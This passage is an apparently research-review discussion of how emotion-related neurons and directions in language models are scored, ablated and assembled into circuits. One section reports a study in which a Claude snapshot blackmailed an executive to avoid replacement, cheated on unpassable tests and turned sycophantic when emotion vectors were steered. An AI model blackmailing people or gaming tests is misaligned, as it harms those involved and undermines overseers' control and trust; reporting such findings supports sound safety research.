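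More recent evidence shows that a single neuron can sometimes change an answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 50 questions, such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. They used a gradient score to find a neuron in layer 23 that seemed to promote the names of capitals. Scaling its activation to between zero and twice its normal value was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state for most questions. The neuron influences which kind of answer the model gives, but it does not store the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin.

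For emotions, the grammar result is the more worrying one. A neuron that strongly influences the word "anger" may raise that word's probability only in contexts where it is common, or may raise the probabilities of "shouting" and "slammed" just as much. An experiment would have to test several words, including some that often accompany anger but don't express it.

### The choice of output, baseline and prompt

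A gradient score is always relative to an output. If the output is the probability $p_t$ of a word $t$, and $z_j$ is the score the model gives word $j$ before converting scores into probabilities, then

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial a_i} = p_t\Big(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial a_i} - \sum_j p_j\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial a_i}\Big).$$

If a neuron raises $z_t$ by $c$ per unit of activation and affects no other word, the gradient is $p_t(1-p_t)\,c$. This is $0.25c$ when the model gives the word a probability of 0.5, but only about $0.01c$ at 0.99. Prompts on which the model is nearly certain therefore contribute very little to an average of gradients, although they are probably the clearest examples of the emotion.

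The formula also shows that a neuron can score highly for "anger" without being selective for it. If the six emotion words have a probability of 0.1 each, and a neuron raises all their scores by $c$, the gradient for "anger" is $0.1(c - 0.6c)$, or $0.04c$. The neuron would have the same positive score for all six words. An output that compares the emotions avoids both problems:

$$F = z_{\text{anger}} - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{e \neq \text{anger}} z_e.$$

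The general neuron now scores zero, and the gradient no longer shrinks when the model is certain. Arora and colleagues use the same kind of difference, between singular and plural verb forms.

Even so, an output based on emotion words captures only how the model names an emotion. To study how the model expresses an emotion such as anger, a researcher could sum the log-probabilities of the tokens in an angry reply and subtract the same sum for a neutral reply to the same prompt.

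The baseline is the activation that counts as no contribution from the neuron. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) defines the knowledge-neuron score with a general baseline, which can be zero. Arora and colleagues use the neuron's activation on a second prompt that differs only in the property of interest as the baseline. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.0 on an angry text and 2.8 on a matching happy one, with a constant gradient of 0.1. Its score is 0.30 with a baseline of zero but 0.02 with the happy text as the baseline. The neuron matters for the answer but has little to do with the difference between anger and happiness. A baseline of zero can thus give high scores to neurons that the model uses for the task in general, such as those involved in answering questions.

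Finally, a neuron's gradient depends on the prompt. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) found that the same neuron's influence varies between prompts, which limits how far one can use that neuron to control a general skill. Averaging over many texts helps, but positive and negative influences can cancel. A neuron that raises the probability of "anger" on half of the texts and lowers it on the other half could score zero.

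### Cost and cheaper scores

Counting activations takes one forward pass per text. Integrated gradients also need a backward pass for every step, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 steps. Scoring a 32-layer model one layer at a time, with 20 steps per layer, takes 640 gradient calculations per prompt. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), which used the method to find neurons for nouns, verbs and other word classes in Llama 3, calls the scoring the most computationally demanding part of its procedure.

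Attribution patching is a much cheaper alternative. It approximates activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a neuron's activation on one text with its activation $a_i^{*}$ on another and measures the change in the output. Doing this for every neuron in Llama 3 8B at a single token would take 458,752 runs. Attribution patching estimates all these changes from two forward passes and one backward pass:

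$$F(\text{with } a_i^{*}) - F \approx (a_i^{*} - a_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}.$$

With $a_i^{*} = 0$, the estimated change is minus gradient times activation, so the method shares that score's weakness when a neuron is saturated.

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga shifted the activations of randomly chosen neurons in small steps and recorded the probability the model gave to the right answer to factual questions. For shifts of up to 2 in either direction, the effect was nearly linear for 95 per cent of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 65 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B. Single neurons therefore seem to saturate rarely in the Llama model, and gradients should estimate their individual effects fairly well.

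The researchers also compared several scores with the slopes they had measured:

| Score | Correlation with measured slope, Llama 2 7B | Correlation, Llama 3.1 8B | Average running time, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.15 s |
| Integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.51 | 19.35 s |
| Log-probability increase | 0.65 | Not tested | 6.09 s |
| NeurGrad | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.16 s |

NeurGrad, the paper's own method, multiplies the gradient by the sign of the activation. The poor result for the plain gradient is odd, because the slope should equal the gradient for small shifts. Their sizes did agree closely, with an average correlation of 0.96 across models, and only the signs differed. One possible explanation is that a positive shift in the experiment meant a larger absolute value, which is a decrease if the activation is negative. In that case, NeurGrad is gradient times activation,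 ignoring the activation's size. The comparison also puts integrated gradients at a disadvantage, since they estimate a neuron's total contribution and not its slope.

The running times are probably per prompt. If so, scoring the roughly 14,700 dialogues that Lee and colleagues held out would take about 37 minutes with plain gradients and 79 hours with integrated gradients. The actual times would be higher because those dialogues are longer than factual questions.

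The log-probability increase in the table comes from *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024). It measures how much a neuron's contribution raises the log-probability of the target word when one multiplies the residual stream directly by the unembedding matrix. It uses no gradients and skips all later layers, so it probably undervalues neurons in early layers that act through other neurons.

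Arora and colleagues offer a more promising shortcut, RelP, that needs one backward pass. During that pass, it treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ in Swish. Where two branches multiply, as in a gated layer, it halves the gradient. Otherwise, each branch of a product $gu$ would get a credit of $gu$, and the total would be twice the actual amount. A neuron's score is its change in activation multiplied by the modified gradient.

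Researchers tested RelP on sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. They used 300 pairs of sentences to select neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, then replaced the activations of all other neurons with averages. About 200 neurons chosen by RelP were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form on new sentences. Integrated gradients with ten steps needed more neurons for the same result. These counts treat each token position separately, so the same neuron can count more than once.

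Subject-verb agreement may be an easy case for gradient times activation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares scores for whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. On four agreement tasks, gradient times activation was almost as good as integrated gradients. On four arithmetic tasks, it scored 0.14, compared with 0.91 to 1.20 for integrated gradients, where higher values mean that the selected components preserve more of the model's performance. Gradient times activation can therefore work well on one task and fail on another, and a test on emotions would be needed to show whether they are more like agreement or arithmetic.

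### Gradient scores for emotions

Little published work seems to apply gradient scores to emotion neurons. Wang and colleagues account for write vectors, but they measure each neuron's contribution to an emotion direction rather than its influence on an output.

The closest work, including the study of filters in the 2018 review network, concerns sentiment and truthfulness. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga used a gradient-based classifier on 22 tasks, one of which was to label film reviews as positive or negative. For each possible answer, they recorded whether raising a neuron's activation would make that answer more or less likely. They then classified new examples by a vote among the neurons whose direction of influence was most consistent across the training examples. *Truth Neurons* (2025) used integrated gradients to look for neurons, in both attention and feed-forward layers, that influence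 whether a model recognises a statement as true.

The SEV dataset would allow a similar study of emotions, since the activations for one emotion could serve as the baseline for another on the same event. The researcher could use the comparison of angry and neutral replies as the output, average the scores over events and check the ranking on events not used to select the neurons. Ranking neurons by the margin between their two highest scores would still be useful, because a neuron may influence several emotions.

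Such a study would still need to mask the selected neurons together, because both gradient times activation and the one-neuron integral can miss neurons that duplicate one another. If it used the same audio-language models as Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, with the same number of neurons per emotion, it would also show whether gradients find neurons with larger or more selective effects than difference scores, which take much less compute.

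## Scoring neurons by what they add to an emotion direction

A gradient score can also use the residual stream's position along an emotion direction as its output. An emotion direction is a vector that points from the model's average state towards its state for one emotion. Wang and colleagues rank neurons by how far each one pushes the residual stream along this direction. The ranking is informative only if the direction captures something the model uses.

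### Directions from averages

The simplest direction is the difference between two averages. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, ran short positive and negative film reviews through models of the GPT-2 and Pythia families and recorded the residual stream $h$ at the adjective, such as "incredible" or "horrible". With $P$ for the positive reviews and $N$ for the negative ones, the direction is

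$$q = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P} h_p - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n\in N} h_n.$$

The dot product of $q$ with the stream at any other token, called the projection, then measures how positive the model's state is there.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the weights of a trained classifier and 0.83 with a direction found by clustering without labels. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. To test whether a model uses the direction, the researchers paired real review phrases of opposite sentiment and swapped only the part of the stream that lies along it. In Pythia 1.4B, the swap reversed the model's answer for 17.4 per cent of the phrases, against 0.6 per cent for a random direction. Swapping along a direction trained to reverse answers on simple template reviews reversed 53.5 per cent. Averaging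 therefore gives a direction that affects the output, but apparently not the one that affects it most.

In an appendix that anticipates the later work on emotions, Tigges and colleagues also compared every neuron's write vector in GPT-2 small with the sentiment direction. They found an extremely heavy-tailed distribution, with a few neurons aligned far more closely than the rest. One of these was active on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate", and another on "but" after "not bad". Such neurons may help the model revise its estimate of sentiment when a negation changes a word's meaning. The researchers call these examples anecdotal.

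### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) on Anthropic's interpretability team computed directions for 171 emotion words in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, in which a character experiences it. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, then over all the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. Other properties of the text sometimes affected the result, so they also removed the main directions in which the residual stream varies on emotionally neutral text.

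The resulting emotion vectors respond to more than emotion words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, in two prompts that differ only in the dose, 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. In the later layers, the model's state had a larger projection on the "terrified" vector for the higher dose, which is dangerous.

The team then added the vectors to the residual stream. In the first experiment, the model repeatedly chose between two activities from a set of 64, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, those whose projections had correlated more strongly with the original ratings tended to have larger effects ($r = 0.85$).

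Adding the vectors also changed more complex behavior. In one scenario, Claude plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early snapshot of the model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5 per cent of the stream's average length, raised the rate to 72 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Adding the "calm" vector lowered the rate to zero, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66 per cent. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both made blackmail less common, so a general shift towards pleasant or unpleasant states can't explain the result.

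On seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, Claude cheated in about 5 per cent of runs with the "desperate" vector subtracted and about 70 per cent with it added. In one example with the vector added, it cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate. When users held dubious beliefs, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude's replies more sycophantic, and subtracting these vectors made them harsher.

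This is strong evidence that averaged directions can influence a model's behavior. But these experiments change whole vectors, so they don't show which neurons write them. There may also be several directions for one emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues computed separate vectors for the speaker's emotion and the other person's emotion in a dialogue, and found that the two were nearly perpendicular. A neuron that writes along one of them would score close to zero on the other.

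### From a direction to a ranking of neurons

Wang and colleagues ranked neurons in Llama 3.2 3B, using the SEV dataset and its six replies to every event. In each of the 28 layers, their procedure has four steps:

1. Record the residual stream just after the feed-forward layer, at the last token of the prompt. Subtract each event's average over the six emotions, average what remains over all events, and scale the result to length one. This gives the emotion direction $q_e$.
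2. Take the dot product of each neuron's write vector $v_i$ with $q_e$.
3. Multiply it by the neuron's activation $a_i$ on each successful example.
4. Average over the examples and rank the neurons.

A neuron's contribution on one example is therefore

$$c_{i,e} = a_i\,(v_i \cdot q_e).$$

If a neuron's write vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the anger direction and its activation is 3, the neuron moves the residual stream 1.5 units along that direction.

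This is gradient times activation with the projection as the output. Let $F = q_e \cdot x'$, where $x' = \tilde{x} + \sum_j a_j v_j$ is the stream after the feed-forward layer. Then

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i} = v_i \cdot q_e, \qquad a_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i} = a_i\,(v_i \cdot q_e) = c_{i,e}.$$

The projection changes linearly with each activation, so there is no saturation, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the same score. The calculation doesn't need a backward pass. This holds only because the researcher measures the output in the neuron's own layer. If they instead measured the projection ten layers later, or the probability of an angry reply, the gradient would include everything the later layers do with the neuron's output, and the ranking could be quite different.

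The score also shares the weakness of a zero baseline, because step 3 uses the raw activation. A neuron with an activation of 2 under all six instructions and a dot product of 0.3 with the anger direction scores 0.6. It outranks a neuron with a dot product of 0.4 that has an activation of 1 under the anger instruction and 0 under the rest, which scores 0.4. Subtracting the six-emotion average from each activation would reverse the order, with scores of 0 and 0.33. Wang and colleagues compute these differences for a later experiment but don't use them in the ranking.

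### Silencing the top neurons

To test the ranking, Wang and colleagues silenced the top $k$ neurons in every layer at the last token while the model processed new events with an instruction to reply in a given emotion. They added up the stream's projections on the emotion direction over all layers and measured how far this total fell. In Llama 3.2 3B, the total fell steeply when they silenced two neurons per layer and again at four, but silencing more, up to 128, lowered it little further. Silencing random neurons had almost no effect. They conclude that a few neurons dominate emotional expression.

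Much of this result follows from how they chose the neurons. If the researcher silences a set $J$ in one layer and the layer's input stays the same, the projection after that layer changes by exactly

$$\Delta F = -\sum_{i\in J} c_{i,e}.$$

By definition, removing the neurons with the highest average contribution lowers the average projection most. Removing $k$ random neurons lowers it by about $k$ times the average contribution across all neurons, which is small if most neurons contribute little or if positive and negative contributions cancel. Even for a random direction with no meaning, removing the neurons that contribute most to it could still lower the projection much more than removing random ones.

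The experiment could still have failed, because the ranking might not have carried over to new events, or later layers might have compensated for the loss. The result therefore shows that the contributions are fairly stable, although the new events are only a mild test because the researchers generated them by the same procedure as the originals. The random controls also show that the contributions are very uneven and that silencing a few random neurons doesn't disturb the projection. A fairer control would silence random neurons that write equally large vectors to the stream, because the top-ranked neurons probably have unusually large outputs.

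The total is also hard to interpret. From the middle of the network onwards, a loss in one layer usually persists in later layers, where the emotion directions are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities typically above 0.90. A contribution lost eight layers from the end can therefore count eight times.

In a complementary experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt and added to each selected neuron's activation its average difference for the target emotion. The projection rose sharply with the first few neurons and then levelled off. This result also partly follows from the method, because the researchers changed neurons that write along the direction they measured.

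They repeated both experiments on Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives the change in the total projection, with the results for selected neurons averaged over the six emotions:

| Neurons altered per layer | Top neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced | Top neurons raised | Random neurons raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −143 | −0.3 | +51 | +0.1 |
| 4 | −214 | −0.4 | +81 | +0.1 |
| 32 | −472 | −3.1 | +173 | +0.7 |
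| 128 | −632 | −9.8 | +235 | +2.2 |
| 512 | −807 | −41.7 | +278 | +7.8 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as the same pattern as in Llama, but I don't think the numbers support that. The effect of silencing does not level off. The top four neurons per layer account for only about a quarter of the fall at 512, so hundreds of neurons per layer contribute noticeably in this model. For random neurons, the fall roughly quadruples between 128 and 512, much as the formula predicts.

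The random control gives weaker support for the ranking of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Silencing the top-ranked head in every layer of Qwen lowered the projection by an average of 107, while silencing a random head lowered it by 129. The top-ranked heads had a larger effect than random ones only when the researchers silenced more of them. With eight silenced per layer, the projection fell by 512 for top-ranked heads and 323 for random ones. This evidence therefore doesn't show that a small set of top-ranked heads in Qwen is specific to an emotion.

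### Assembling circuits

The neuron ranking covers one layer at a time, so Wang and colleagues also measured how much each layer affects the model's final state. They shifted the model's state slightly along the emotion direction after one attention or feed-forward layer, ran the rest of the model, and recorded how far the final state moved along a reference direction averaged over layers 21 to 25. They then assembled what they call an emotion circuit for each emotion. They allotted each circuit 560 neurons or heads, an average of ten per attention or feed-forward layer. Every layer receives a minimum number, and more influential layers receive more.

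The circuits for different emotions had an average neuron overlap of 0.056 and a head overlap of 0.454. Wang and colleagues infer that each emotion has its own neurons, whereas the attention heads are largely shared. However, the low neuron overlap is partly a result of the scoring method, which puts neurons that serve several emotions equally at a disadvantage. Before scaling, the six emotion directions sum to zero because each is a difference from their common average. No write vector can therefore have a positive dot product with all six, and a neuron that pushes the stream towards anger must at the same time push it away from at least one other emotion.

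Chance alone would also produce very different overlaps for heads and neurons. Llama 3.2 3B has 24 attention heads in each layer but 8,192 feed-forward neurons. If each circuit contained ten heads per layer, two circuits chosen at random would share about 42 per cent of their heads, or about 26 per cent of all the heads in either circuit. With ten neurons per layer, they would share about 0.1 per cent of their neurons. These figures are rough guides, because the paper doesn't define its overlap measure and the real circuits are not spread evenly over the layers. Even so, chance could account for much of the 0.454 overlap between heads, because each layer has so few. The neuron overlap is low, but far higher than chance would predict.

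### Emotion in the generated text

The most important test concerns the text itself, since neither the direction nor the ranking guarantees what the model will write. With no emotion in the instruction, the researchers added the average differences to all the neurons and heads in a circuit and let the model reply to new events. They compared this with naming the emotion in the prompt and with steering, which adds the emotion direction directly to the residual stream in layers 11 to 20. The figures are the percentages of replies with the intended emotion:

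| Model and method | Anger | Sadness | Happiness | Fear | Surprise | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction | 100 | 99.8 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, steering | 93.3 | 96.0 | 99.6 | 96.9 | 67.7 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, circuit | 98.1 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.8 | 93.5 | 94.2 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, steering | 0.6 | 4.9 | 93.3 | 0 | 92.6 | 3.7 |
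| Qwen2.5 7B, circuit (double strength) | 18.3 | 56.7 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 94.8 | 100 |

In Llama, the circuits succeeded in 99.65 per cent of cases, failing in only ten of the 2,880 replies. When the researchers used the anger circuit, almost all the replies were angry, even those to good news, so the change inside the model clearly affects its output. Some replies contained spontaneous exclamations such as "Whoa?!". These results are much better evidence than the projections, because they don't follow from how the researchers ranked the neurons.

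However, this evidence is about whole circuits. Wang and colleagues give no success rate for text produced by altering the neurons alone, and the attention heads may account for much of the effect. With ten heads per layer, a circuit would include over 40 per cent of the model's heads. The activation differences added to the circuit also come from prompts that named the emotion. Wang and colleagues overlook this confound in their lay summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and attribute all differences in activation to the emotion mechanism. Testing a random circuit of the same size, with its own activation differences, would show how much the choice of components affects the text.

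GPT-4o mini again judged whether each reply matched the target emotion. This yes-or-no test is easier to pass than a choice among six emotions, since a reply that sounds both angry and disgusted could count as a success for either. The easier test matters for the claim that circuits outperform instructions in Llama, where the success rates are 99.65 and 98.96 per cent respectively, but it matters little for the contrast between 0 and 100 per cent.

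The Llama result did not fully carry over to Qwen. Steering Qwen produced happiness and surprise in over 92 per cent of replies, but anger, sadness, fear and disgust in less than 5 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions. I doubt this is the whole explanation, because Qwen expressed all four in more than 87 per cent of replies when prompted to, and altering the circuit produced disgust every time. The steering procedure may work better on Llama.

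Even at double strength, Qwen's circuits succeeded in only 66 per cent of cases, and success often depended on the event. The sadness circuit produced sad replies to 96 per cent of negative events but only 32 per cent of positive ones, while the happiness circuit fell from 100 per cent on positive events to 60 per cent on negative ones. Differences this large imply that the circuits do not work the same way in every context.

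The projection also predicted Qwen's replies poorly. Raising the top 128 neurons per layer increased the anger projection by 231 and the happiness projection by 225. Yet the anger circuit produced angry replies in 18 per cent of cases, while the happiness circuit produced happy replies in 87 per cent. The two interventions are not identical, but the gap is a reason not to treat a change in projection as a change in expressed emotion. Showing that the top-ranked neurons are necessary for expressing anger would require silencing them under the anger instruction and having judges label the replies without knowing the target emotion.

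## Where emotion neurons lie and how many there are

Counting the selected emotion neurons in each layer might show at what stage a model processes emotion. A neuron in the first layer can draw on only one round of attention, so it probably responds mostly to individual words. A neuron in the last layer adds directly to the state from which the model predicts the next token. But three groups applied an entropy score to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and reported different locations for the neurons.

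### Layer profiles

Lee and colleagues found few emotion neurons in the bottom layers of this 32-layer model. The number rose sharply in the middle layers and then declined, with a slight increase near the end. Zheng and colleagues describe low values for the first 25 layers, then a steep rise to a peak at the top.

In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) found roughly 100 to 300 neurons per emotion in each layer. They used five sets of English texts: tweets, everyday dialogues, scenarios written by a language model, people's descriptions of events, and the same descriptions with the emotion words masked.

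The two profiles of the 70-billion-parameter model also conflict. Lee and colleagues describe values that are high from the first layers through the middle and then decline gradually towards the top, whereas Zheng and colleagues describe high values at both ends.

Other researchers have looked for emotion in the model's internal states instead of in single neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) studied how several families of models infer a person's emotion from text, and concluded that specific regions of the network represent the emotion. Maheswaran and Desarkar describe these regions as the intermediate layers.

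| Study | Model | Material | Score | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers | Synthetic dialogues | Entropy | Peak in the middle, slight rise near the end |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers | DailyDialog | Entropy, printed without scaling | Low for 25 layers, peak at the top |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers | Five sets of texts | Entropy | About 100 to 300 per emotion in each layer |
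| Lee and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, 80 layers | Synthetic dialogues | Entropy | High at the bottom and in the middle, declining towards the top |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, 80 layers | DailyDialog | Entropy, printed without scaling | High at the bottom and the top |
| Zhao, Schuller and Sisman | Three audio-language models, 28 layers each | Podcast speech | Mean difference and margin | Layers 0, 6 to 8 and 19 to 22 |
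| Tak and colleagues | Several families | Descriptions of emotional situations | None (internal states) | Intermediate layers |

In the audio-language models, few of the selected neurons lay in layers 15 to 18, near the layers where Lee and colleagues found the most in Llama. Their distribution across layers also varied with the score and the emotion, and was most distinctive for neutral speech. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman found similar clusters in Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. But all three build on the text model Qwen2.5 7B, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated models.

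The cluster in layer 0 has no counterpart in Lee and colleagues' profile of the 8B model, possibly because an audio encoder processes the speech before it reaches this layer. Neurons there could then respond to loudness or pitch without further processing by the layers above.

### Why the profiles of Llama 3.1 8B differ

The two conflicting studies clearly differ in their data. Lee and colleagues used over 50,000 dialogues written to express fear as vividly as possible. Maheswaran and Desarkar used a sample from DailyDialog, where fear is rare, and had only 45 training examples of fear and 106 of disgust, compared with 200 for each of the other emotions. With so little text, a rarely active neuron can easily have low entropy by chance.

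But the data probably can't explain the whole conflict, because Maheswaran and Desarkar found emotion neurons throughout the network, and one of their five datasets came from DailyDialog.

The formula is another possible explanation. If Zheng and colleagues used their formula as printed, without scaling, their profile would mainly show where neurons with extreme overall activity are common.

Even the correct formula could distort a layer profile, because frequently active neurons can't reach low entropy. If neurons are typically active on 2 per cent of tokens in one layer and 50 per cent in another, the first layer would have more low-entropy neurons even if both were equally informative about emotion. A minimum-activity threshold would have the opposite effect, removing neurons from the first layer, so the profile could also change with the threshold.

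It also matters what the curves measure. Both groups use the word "activation" when they describe them, and Zheng and colleagues summarize their finding as stronger activation in the upper layers. A plot of activation strength can look very different from a plot of neuron counts:

| | Selected neurons | Average activation | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15 | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Layer 31 | 50 | 2.0 | 100 |

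In this invented example, layer 15 has twice as many emotion neurons as layer 31, but layer 31 has five times the total activation. If activations in Llama generally grow towards the top of the network, a plot of activation strength would peak in the top layers for almost any set of neurons.

The prompt could also affect where emotion neurons appear. Maheswaran and Desarkar found more of them in the final layer when the prompt asked for the emotion than when it contained only the text. Lee and colleagues also asked the model to name the emotion, which might explain the slight rise they found in the last layers. But the prompts can't explain why one study found a peak in the middle layers and the other found one at the top, unless the two studies' prompts had very different effects.

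The formula and the choice of what to plot therefore seem more likely causes than the data. A researcher could test this by applying the scaled formula to both datasets and plotting counts and average activations separately. Repeating the selection with shuffled emotion labels would show how much of each profile comes from general differences between layers. If the neurons selected with shuffled labels had the same profile, the peak would not be evidence of anything specific to emotion.

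### Where a model represents emotion

Classifiers trained on internal states have also produced conflicting results. Tak and colleagues found emotion in the intermediate layers, while Di Palma and colleagues found it in the early ones. Maheswaran and Desarkar suspected that the prompts and datasets were responsible for the disagreement. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish six emotions using the residual stream at the last token, and they repeated this with different prompts.

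On tweets, the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows, with layers numbered from 0:

| Prompt | Layer 3 | Layer 15 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Short instruction to name the emotion | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Longer instruction to name the emotion | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Instruction with two solved examples | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

With the text alone, the classifier's accuracy peaked in the early layers and then fell slightly. With the short instruction, accuracy kept rising until about layer 25. Maheswaran and Desarkar conclude that a model keeps information about emotion up to the last layer if predicting the next token requires it, and may otherwise replace it. This would explain why one study found emotion in early layers and the other found it in later ones.

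The longer instruction doesn't fit this explanation well. It made the same request as the short one in more words, yet the accuracies were almost the same as with no instruction, so something besides whether the prompt asks for the emotion must matter. The researchers added the longer instruction to check whether length explained the benefit of the solved examples. The result ruled that out, but they don't explain why the longer wording removed the benefit of the short one.

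The classifier also scored higher on texts that express their emotion more clearly. Even without an instruction, it reached 0.89 by layer 3 on the scenarios written by a language model, which avoid emotion words but aim to evoke one strong emotion. On the tweets, it never exceeded 0.57 without an instruction. Lee and colleagues' dialogues are probably closer to the scenarios than to the tweets in how clearly they express emotion.

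Classification results for the feed-forward layers' output changed across the network in much the same way as those for the residual stream. On tweets with the short instruction, a classifier that used only this output scored 0.56 at layer 3 and 0.79 at layer 27. Emotion is therefore readable from the feed-forward output across much of the network, including layers where Lee and colleagues found relatively few emotion neurons. Many neurons with weak preferences could together carry this information even if none had low enough entropy to be selected.

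Maheswaran and Desarkar also used activation patching, in which they replaced part of the model's internal state with the state from a text expressing another emotion and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. Replacing the feed-forward or attention output rarely had this effect, even across five consecutive layers. Only replacing the residual stream had a high success rate. This overwrites everything that earlier layers have added, whereas replacing the output of five layers leaves the other layers' contributions in place. The result therefore suggests that no short run of feed-forward layers determines the answer.

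According to Maheswaran and Desarkar's summary, Tak and colleagues attribute the emotion representation in the residual stream to attention. If they are right, feed-forward neurons in the middle layers may often respond to emotion that attention has already brought into the token's vector. The layers with the most selective neurons would then be where neurons can detect the emotion rather than where the model works it out. The study also found that models represent appraisals as well as the names of emotions. Appraisals are judgments about a situation that give rise to emotions, according to one psychological theory. When Tak and colleagues altered a model's representation of appraisals, the emotions in its output changed as the theory predicts.

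### Counts

Lee and colleagues give the sizes of all six sets for the 8B model but only three for the 70B model. The 70B model has exactly five times as many neurons, so if an emotion's share of the network stayed the same, its set would be five times as large.

| Emotion | 8B | Five times the 8B count | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1,882 | 9,410 | 7,910 |
| Fear | 1,629 | 8,145 | Not stated |
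| Disgust | 1,598 | 7,990 | Not stated |
| Sadness | 1,570 | 7,850 | 8,314 |
| Happiness | 1,320 | 6,600 | Not stated |
| Surprise | 1,070 | 5,350 | 4,976 |
| Sum | 9,069 | 45,345 | Between about 36,100 and 46,100 |

The 70B total is a range because three counts are missing. The paper states that sadness has the largest set and surprise the smallest, so the missing counts must lie between those two counts.

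The six emotion sets for the 8B model add up to about twice the 4,588 neurons that the 1 per cent cut-off selects, because some neurons belong to more than one set. Each neuron can be counted again at most five times, so the 4,481 repeat counts must come from at least 897 neurons, about a fifth of the selection. If no neuron belonged to more than two sets, 4,481 neurons, or 98 per cent of the selection, would belong to two.

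The number of emotion neurons depends on the cut-off used to select them. Maheswaran and Desarkar must have used a looser cut-off than Lee and colleagues. An average of 200 neurons per layer would give them 6,400 for a single emotion, more than Lee and colleagues selected for all six together.

Only the relative sizes of the sets can be informative. In the 8B model, the four emotions that are usually unpleasant have the four largest sets. We would expect this if many neurons respond to unpleasantness in general, since each such neuron could belong to all four sets. Much of the large anger set may therefore consist of neurons that are not specific to anger.

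In the 70B model, the sadness set overtakes the anger set in size. Relative to the size of the network, the anger set shrank by 16 per cent, the surprise set shrank by 7 per cent and the sadness set grew by 6 per cent. Lee and colleagues suggest that both training and size affect how a model represents emotions. But they don't report how much the counts vary between samples of dialogues, so it's unclear whether these changes are meaningful. Selecting the neurons separately on two halves of the data would give an estimate of that variation.

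The set for surprise may be small because surprise is harder to separate from the other emotions, since a surprised speaker can also be happy or afraid. Surprise also had the fewest dialogues, but a lack of data probably doesn't explain the small set. A smaller sample makes activation probabilities noisier, which should create more false peaks for surprise and make its set larger.

### Overlap between emotions

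In the 8B model, the neurons for anger and disgust overlap by 48 per cent, and those for fear and sadness also have a relatively high overlap. Happiness neurons overlap with those for anger or disgust by only 4 to 8 per cent. In the 70B model, the overlap is 43 per cent for anger and disgust and about 3 per cent for anger and happiness.

Lee and colleagues don't define their overlap ratio. It is probably the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one, because it is the same in both directions even though the sets differ in size. If so, the anger and disgust sets of the 8B model share about 1,130 neurons, which is 60 per cent of the anger neurons and 71 per cent of the disgust neurons.

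Some overlap would arise by chance, because all six sets come from the same 4,588 neurons. If membership in one set were unrelated to membership in another, anger and disgust would share about

$$\frac{1{,}882 \times 1{,}598}{4{,}588} \approx 656$$

neurons, and their overlap ratio would be

$$\frac{656}{1{,}882 + 1{,}598 - 656} \approx 0.23.$$

The observed 0.48 is about twice what chance would produce. For happiness paired with anger or disgust, the same calculation gives 0.19 to 0.20, and the observed values of 0.04 to 0.08 are less than half that. The neurons seem to reflect the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. But vocabulary could produce the same pattern, since angry and disgusted speakers use many of the same words.

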